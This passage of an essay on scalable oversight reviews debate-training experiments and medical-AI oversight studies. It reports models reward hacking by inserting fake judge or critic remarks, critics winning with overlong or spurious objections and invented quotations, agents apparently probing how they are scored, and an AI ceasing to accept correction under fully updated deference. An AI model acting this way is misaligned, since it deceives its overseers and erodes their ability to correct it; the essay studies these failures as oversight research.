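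Letting the models settle most questions themselves helps a judge who can only guess, but it hurts a good judge, who never gets to correct the mistakes the models share. Jiang and colleagues prove, assuming the models reason honestly, that this method is better when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. The result is encouraging for getting correct answers from cooperative AIs, but less so for oversight, because a judge who approves whatever two AIs agree on would not catch them if they shared a wrong aim.

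### Debate as a training method

All these experiments used models that had already been trained, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. Training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge, so it could learn to earn a high score without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge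 saw the same problem as the debaters but never saw the correct answer.

Without a critic, the model learned to write fake remarks from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
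| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the later stage of training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic and declined without it. This matters for tasks with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, yet it helped to train a model that solved 75%. This is the best evidence so far that an overseer with less skill than the AI and no extra facts can still provide useful corrections.

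The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, they grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such a limit, debate training normally produces a critic that exploits the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues at about the same time, solutions improved, but the critic did learn to win with spurious objections.

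Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could see the solution. In the story experiments, software had made invented quotations impossible. When the solver was allowed to reply to the critique, the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the normal one.

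Another test rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic made slow progress, while a model trained only to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, so recognising the right answer was easier than getting this judge to accept it.

### Wider gaps between judge and AI

These judges were only somewhat weaker than the models they judged. The evidence on larger gaps is mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, including weak judges, although the effect was smaller than in earlier work. Supporters of debate hope for this result because overseers would then benefit as AI improves. But debate did little for judges that were much weaker than the debaters, or that were the same model as the debaters. Debate may work best when the debaters are capable enough to notice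 what the judge missed, but not so far ahead that the judge can't follow them.

Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured such gaps with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to infer players' strength from wins and losses. The study compared four contests between an overseer and a stronger AI, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For the same rating gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate. In all four contests, they succeeded less often as the AI they oversaw became stronger.

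### What the theory requires of the judge

The theoretical case for debate is that the debaters can narrow a large dispute to a question small enough for the judge to answer. Suppose Alice gives a total for 1,024 numbers and Bob says it is wrong. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

1. Alice states the total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her overall figure.
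2. Bob picks the half whose total he disputes.
3. They repeat this with that half, then with half of that, and so on.

After ten rounds, Alice and Bob are arguing about a single number, and the judge looks it up. If Alice's original total was wrong, at least one of her two subtotals must be wrong in every round, and Bob can always point to it. If her total was right, she can give true subtotals in every round, and Bob will have no false one to point to. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

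Irving, Christiano and Amodei made a far more general version of this argument using complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that Alice is right if she can make an opening argument and then answer any reply Bob gives in each round, so that the judge finds for her after examining the finished exchange. A judge limited to quick calculations could in principle settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time.

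The judge may not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define a measure of how much of a debate the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and prove that a very small part can be enough even for complex problems.

The judge in this theory needs no private information. Alice and Bob can both see the list. But the judge must be able to answer each small question reliably, which requires something to check the answer against. The judge can confirm a fact directly once the debaters have found the right one, whereas in the off-switch games where the AI had the decisive fact, the human had to infer it from the AI's request.

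These experiments may not cover the kind of advantage that AI will have. Lechner and colleagues argue that this advantage is likely to come more from facts about the world that AI has learned and people have not than from raw computing power. If a dispute depends on how a protein behaves and nobody has measured it, the judge cannot look up the answer, and someone would have to run an experiment. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted, the debaters may also agree on a premise that the judge rejects, and then neither has a reason to defend it.

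Some arguments are also harder to divide into parts than a sum is. A dishonest debater can make a case that sounds persuasive but is very hard to evaluate. To counter this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones (*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*).

A judge has to answer even small questions very reliably. A judge who answers each question correctly 98% of the time gets all of ten questions right only 82% of the time, and all of 20 only 67%. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this problem for a person who checks a single AI's argument piece by piece and rejects it if any check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Extra checks also leave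 the person less effort for each one. Many small checks are therefore better than one large check only if each is easy enough to make up for both drawbacks.

Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges detected some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable.

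### Mistakes a debater can aim for

Judges' random mistakes are easier to deal with than shared ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three share a misconception, adding judges does not help, and a debater trained to win has a strong incentive to steer the debate towards it. The critic that won with long critiques had found a shared mistake of this kind.

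Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage in training. When a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can eventually settle near the share of labels that are wrong. They construct debate problems in which this fails. Debaters could learn these problems with d mistakes if the judge never erred, but with k wrong verdicts the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times k, and d has no upper limit. These problems are worst cases built for the proof, so they don't show how much damage wrong verdicts usually do.

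One proposed remedy is a jury whose members make different mistakes. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not help panels of model judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when seven judges came from a mix of models, and slightly lowered it when all seven were copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels were also instructed to adopt different personalities, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

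*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the rules of the debate. Suppose judges are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may choose up to 1% of all possible questions and dictate the judge's answers to them. If Alice can still win, her case does not depend on any particular 1% of answers, including the ones judges get wrong.

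This protection can make Alice lose even when she is right, because some true claims depend on only a few answers. A comment on the post gives the example of a claim about whether one particular computer program will ever stop running. The relevant questions are such a tiny share of the questions about all possible programs that Bob could rewrite the answers to all of them, and Alice would lose.

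It is also unclear which questions the 1% should be measured over. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while skilled debaters could steer them to unfamiliar questions that they usually get wrong. Irving acknowledges this problem but does not solve it. The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose the percentage when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. One reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time could answer some questions better, which would give a rough estimate of the error rate. The other is to raise the percentage until it starts to block useful work and then lower it a little, but the level of protection would then depend on how much lost work developers will tolerate, regardless of the judges' real error rate.

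## What is left for the overseer when the model has the same facts

In debate experiments, the judge usually starts out knowing less than the AI. Doctors still often know things about a patient that the hospital's software does not, but this advantage shrinks as models gain access to medical records and begin to interview patients. A doctor with fewer facts than the software might still know better what to ask a particular patient.

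### Choosing what to ask

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares a human and an algorithm that each estimate something about a person, such as how ill a patient is. The algorithm receives the same long list of facts about every patient. The human can take in fewer facts but may learn different ones about each patient, such as one patient's sleep and another's money worries. Both draw correct conclusions from the facts they have. The value of context is how much a patient gains when the human learns the best possible set of extra facts, compared with using only the standard ones.

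This value can be large. In one example, a patient's true score is +c if a standard test result matches one particular fact out of 99 extra facts, and −c if it does not. Without that fact, the best estimate is 0, but a human who has it knows the score exactly.

Such cases are rare if people have no idea beforehand how the extra facts relate to illness, and so consider any pattern as plausible as the same pattern with the facts relabelled. Iakovlev and Liang prove that, under this assumption, the average value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows, even if the most useful facts come out in every conversation.

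For example, suppose 20 yes-or-no facts divide patients into about a million kinds, and the severity of each kind is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A human who learns two of the facts can only narrow a patient down to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 kinds, so her best estimate is their average severity, which is almost exactly 0. Even if she chooses the best of the 190 possible pairs of facts, her estimate will rarely be more than 0.01 from 0. An algorithm with 18 of the facts averages over only four kinds, so its estimate is typically about 0.5 from 0.

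If the human learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, then under mild conditions anyone who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts. But someone who dislikes risk and whose pay depends on the evaluation does better with the human, because an estimate from fewer facts varies less.

The result can fail when people already know that a certain fact matters. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Meehl's broken leg is another such fact. The result can also fail when so few facts matter that the patient can mention them all. Doctors ask about fasting or recent travel because they already know these matter, so the result may not apply to their best questions. The result also leaves out facts that the algorithm cannot get.

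### When the model can ask questions too

Language models can also adapt their questions to the patient. *Depth or Description* (2026) gives a constructed case where this ability matters a great deal. The simplest version has five facts. One of them reveals which of two pairs matters for this person, and the answer depends on both facts in that pair. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.03.

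A questioner who can adapt first asks which pair matters and then asks about that pair, which gives a payoff of 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.91. With a fixed list too short to include everything, the questioner can do no better than ask about the same pair every time. That pair matters only half the time, so the average payoff is 0.5 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44. Real data may seldom have this structure.

Adaptive questions seem to help most with unusual people, for whom a human's judgment might seem most necessary. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), a model chose which questions to ask students in order to predict their answers to other questions. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on random questions, and the percentage gain was more than ten times as large for answers that fewer than 30% of students gave as for all answers.

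But a model that can adapt its questions does not always learn more. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 26 people answered both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions in interviews. A language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to other questions. It was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points.

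Models have also begun to question real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Google's AMIE system at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed patients by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, choosing questions to fill gaps in its list of possible diagnoses. The patients then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as usual. For 98 patients, reviewers compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

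Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they had often read AMIE's interview as well. Brodeur and colleagues think that AMIE's lack of context probably contributed to its less practical plans. The trial cannot show how much, because the clinicians may also have been better at judging which tests were worth the money.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave doctors and models access to the same facts. Both started with a few sentences about a difficult case from a medical journal. They could then question a separate language model, the gatekeeper, which had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it.

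| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing a panel of five doctors | 79.9% | $2,397 |

One member of the imaginary panel had the job of rejecting expensive tests that would reveal little. So at least some of the models' wastefulness comes from how people instruct them rather than from missing facts. The gap in accuracy may be much smaller in routine care, where most cases are less puzzling.

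Doctors still do much better than AI on some tasks. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a trial on interpreting electrical tests of nerves and muscles, doctors' reports averaged 0.94 with or without AI help, while the AI's own reports scored 0.70.

### Passing opinions between doctors and models

Doctors can also give a model their opinion of a case. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the description alone, then listed them again after seeing a clinician's diagnoses and suggested next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

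When the clinician gave an expert list that included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone, and 5.4 points less often when the clinician's list left it out. The clinicians added no facts about the patient, so any real improvement came from their judgment. But Lopez and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the models copying the right diagnosis from the expert list.

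The models also copied dangerous advice. Clinicians had graded the misleading next steps by how much harm they might do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that could cause death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only advice that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average from 32.1% to 5.3%. In further tests on three models, saying that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading input.

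An overseer who shares an opinion with the model too early may lose an independent check. If the model adopts a doctor's diagnosis, for example, the doctor may mistake its agreement for a second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by having the model answer before it sees the doctor's diagnosis.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors used advice from a model. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases, with one physician per case, and could revise each plan after reading an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. The physicians and the AI had the same description of each patient, so the AI's contribution was mainly medical knowledge that a generalist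 might lack. The physicians also contributed judgment. When the AI advised starting thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, one physician rejected the advice.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the AI's advice, since no group reviewed its plans again without it. The grading also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which could favour a model that lists every test in the textbook over a doctor who skips a low-value test to spare the patient a trip.

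### Facts that still reach only the clinician

Written cases leave out what a doctor learns by meeting the patient. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied an online clinic where an AI questioned patients, read their records and made recommendations before they saw a doctor by video. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of 461 visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while doctors were better at adapting to information that came up during the visit, after the AI had made its recommendations.

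The comparison may favour the AI, because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from it, its maker funded the study, and the sample excluded 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to give full recommendations. It is also unclear whether the doctors looked at the AI's advice.

An AI that works during the visit might also use later information. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without one, after statistical adjustment.

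AMIE could not examine patients or hear their tone of voice. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that software that transcribes consultations could give a model the findings a doctor says aloud, and that a camera might capture part of the examination. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that their written cases also leave out what patients want and what local services can provide.

Models can learn local practice if someone describes it to them. The models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested followed American guidance 11.1 percentage points more often than the corresponding international guidance. Giving them the right regional guideline raised their international scores by 18.9 points. A hospital could similarly tell a model which scans it offers and how long patients must wait.

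Patients' wishes are harder to supply in advance. A patient may not know how much risk to accept until someone explains the options, and may change their mind later. A model could have that conversation, but some patients may tell a person things they would not tell a model. In the Boston trial, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

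### Learning from overrides

An override can also pass a clinician's knowledge to a model. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. An override shows that a clinician preferred one action to another, and the patient's later records show what happened. The paper divides overrides into five types.

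| Type | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, and the chart does not mention it | The facts it uses about patients |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because of a high potassium reading | Its estimate of which treatment is best |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
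| Capability | The clinician has never started a patient on this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Singh and colleagues want overrides to become rarer as the judgment behind them is built into the recommendations. If this works, explaining an override well reduces the need for later ones. For example, if doctors explain that they dismiss a penicillin warning when the patient has already taken the drug safely, the software could learn to check for earlier doses. The Alabama hospital's records contained earlier doses for most of its allergy alerts.

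How much of their advantage overseers lose by explaining an override depends on the type of override. Once a system has learned what a high potassium reading means for a heart drug, it can apply the lesson to every later patient. When a doctor explains that a patient is not taking a medicine, the system learns that it should check whether patients take their medicines, but someone still has to ask each new patient.

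Fewer overrides could also mean that clinicians have stopped objecting, which would be dangerous if the system had learned the wrong lesson. A similar danger appears in the argument about fully updated deference, where an AI stops accepting correction once it believes it knows its overseers' goals. Patients' outcomes offer some protection, but they show only what happened after the treatment a patient received, not what would have happened with the alternative. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that uses such a system, have not published tests of their proposal yet.

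An overseer's acceptance of an AI's answers can also mislead the system. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 online visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had access to the list when they chose, so the figure measures agreement rather than the AI's accuracy.

### When an override reflects the clinician's limits

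Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's blood results and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training refers the patient to a cardiologist because he has never started anyone on the drug. Another new clinician accepts the recommendation because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Only the experienced doctor's decision is good evidence about the recommendation.

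Their proposed system would therefore give more weight to skilled clinicians. If one of two actions is better by an amount D, the clinician chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD)),

where β rises with skill. Suppose the system starts out thinking that its recommendation is equally likely to be better or worse than the alternative by D. If βD is 3 for an expert, the expert's override raises the chance that the recommendation was worse to 95%. If βD is 0.5 for a novice, the novice's override raises it to only 62%.

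If 35 of 50 clinicians avoid a drug because they do not feel able to manage it, a system that ignores clinicians' skill might wrongly treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It would be better to help those clinicians use the drug.

Clinicians do not record why they override the system, so it has to infer their reasons from patterns of behaviour. A nurse practitioner who refers a patient to a cardiologist may lack confidence, or the patient may have told him something that makes the recommended drug unsuitable. If the system discounts his override because he is inexperienced, it also discards any private information behind it.

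Clinicians' overrides can also be wrong more often than right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, about two thirds of them were wrong, so a system that treated every override as a correction would have learned mostly wrong diagnoses from them.

### Answers kept secret on purpose

Overseers can also know things a model doesn't by withholding information from it. Developers test models on questions whose answers the models have not seen, and the test loses its value if those answers leak. Suppose a weaker model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and a stronger one 90%. Both have memorised the answers to some of the test questions and must solve the rest.

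| Share of answers memorised | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 80% | 92% | 98% | 6 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the pass mark is 90%, the weaker model passes once it has memorised three quarters of the answers, although it still fails 40% of new problems. An overseer who relied on its score would trust it too much.

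Nori and colleagues kept the newest 56 of their 304 cases as a hidden test set, partly because many of them were published after the models' training data ended. They also had to keep the gatekeeper from giving hints. At first, it replied "Not Available" when someone asked for a test that was not in the published case. This suggested that the test was irrelevant, so they had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

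Hidden questions become less useful as developers reuse them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes software that can write replacements at a chosen level of difficulty, although people still need to check them for bias. Overseers can also use information that emerges after the model answers. Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's diagnoses with each patient's records as they stood eight weeks after the appointment, which AMIE could not have seen. Even then, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients.

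Withholding test answers from a model is different from withholding facts it needs for its work. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the guidance passage each question was based on, its score rose from 83.1% to 96.2%. A patient benefits if the model has that passage, but an overseer testing what the model knows unaided has to withhold it.

A model can also exploit the scoring rule without knowing any answers. If it knew that graders punish omissions more than unnecessary tests, it could list every test it can. Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, but a model may work it out from its rewards during training, as a critic did in the debate experiments when it learned that long critiques won. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the main motive of the agents in one security incident seemed to be learning how they were scored.

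An overseer can use secret tests to learn how far to trust a model in general, even if the overseer could not have solved the problems unaided. The results do not identify which of the model's answers outside the tests are wrong. Someone must also be able to establish the right answers to the test problems, which becomes harder as the problems go beyond what people can solve or check.

### Authority without extra knowledge

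Some arguments for keeping a human in charge do not depend on the human catching more errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who also helped lead the AMIE trial. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, but argue that treatment often has no single correct answer because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients also differ from the people in clinical trials, so departing from the standard treatment is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

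Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose." They think AI cannot take over this responsibility, however accurate it becomes.

Part of this argument still depends on the doctor knowing things the model does not, such as a patient's goals and unusual circumstances. A model could learn these and take them into account. The argument about accountability would still hold. Even if a doctor and a model always chose the same treatment, the patient could demand an explanation from the doctor, and a court or licensing board could hold the doctor responsible.

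This does not mean that a doctor must review every decision, because the hospital or the company that built the model could be held responsible instead. American law has not settled who is responsible. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) notes that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate the models and who should pay when something goes wrong.

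The main objection is that authority alone does not catch errors. The clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations can refuse any of them. Refusing more often would not necessarily help. In the veto example, the AI had the same aims as the overseer and all the relevant facts, and the overseer's mistakes lowered the AI's payoff.

Accountability can even discourage a justified override. BMJ (2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI has flagged as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary care, but a specialist who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Medical Economics reports a warning from researchers that doctors face a "no-win" situation when they bear full responsibility for tools they may not fully understand. The researchers want hospitals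 to provide training, feedback and support instead of leaving the problem to individual doctors.

Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician truly owns a decision only by thinking it through and having something at stake in the result, so they do not defend a doctor who merely signs off on the AI's decisions. Thinking a decision through takes time. In the Boston trial, a physician watched each of AMIE's 100 conversations live and could stop it, but no physician had to. Physicians spoke up about three patients, once to correct AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come. That correction required only the transcript and the date, but someone had to be reading closely enough to notice the mistake.
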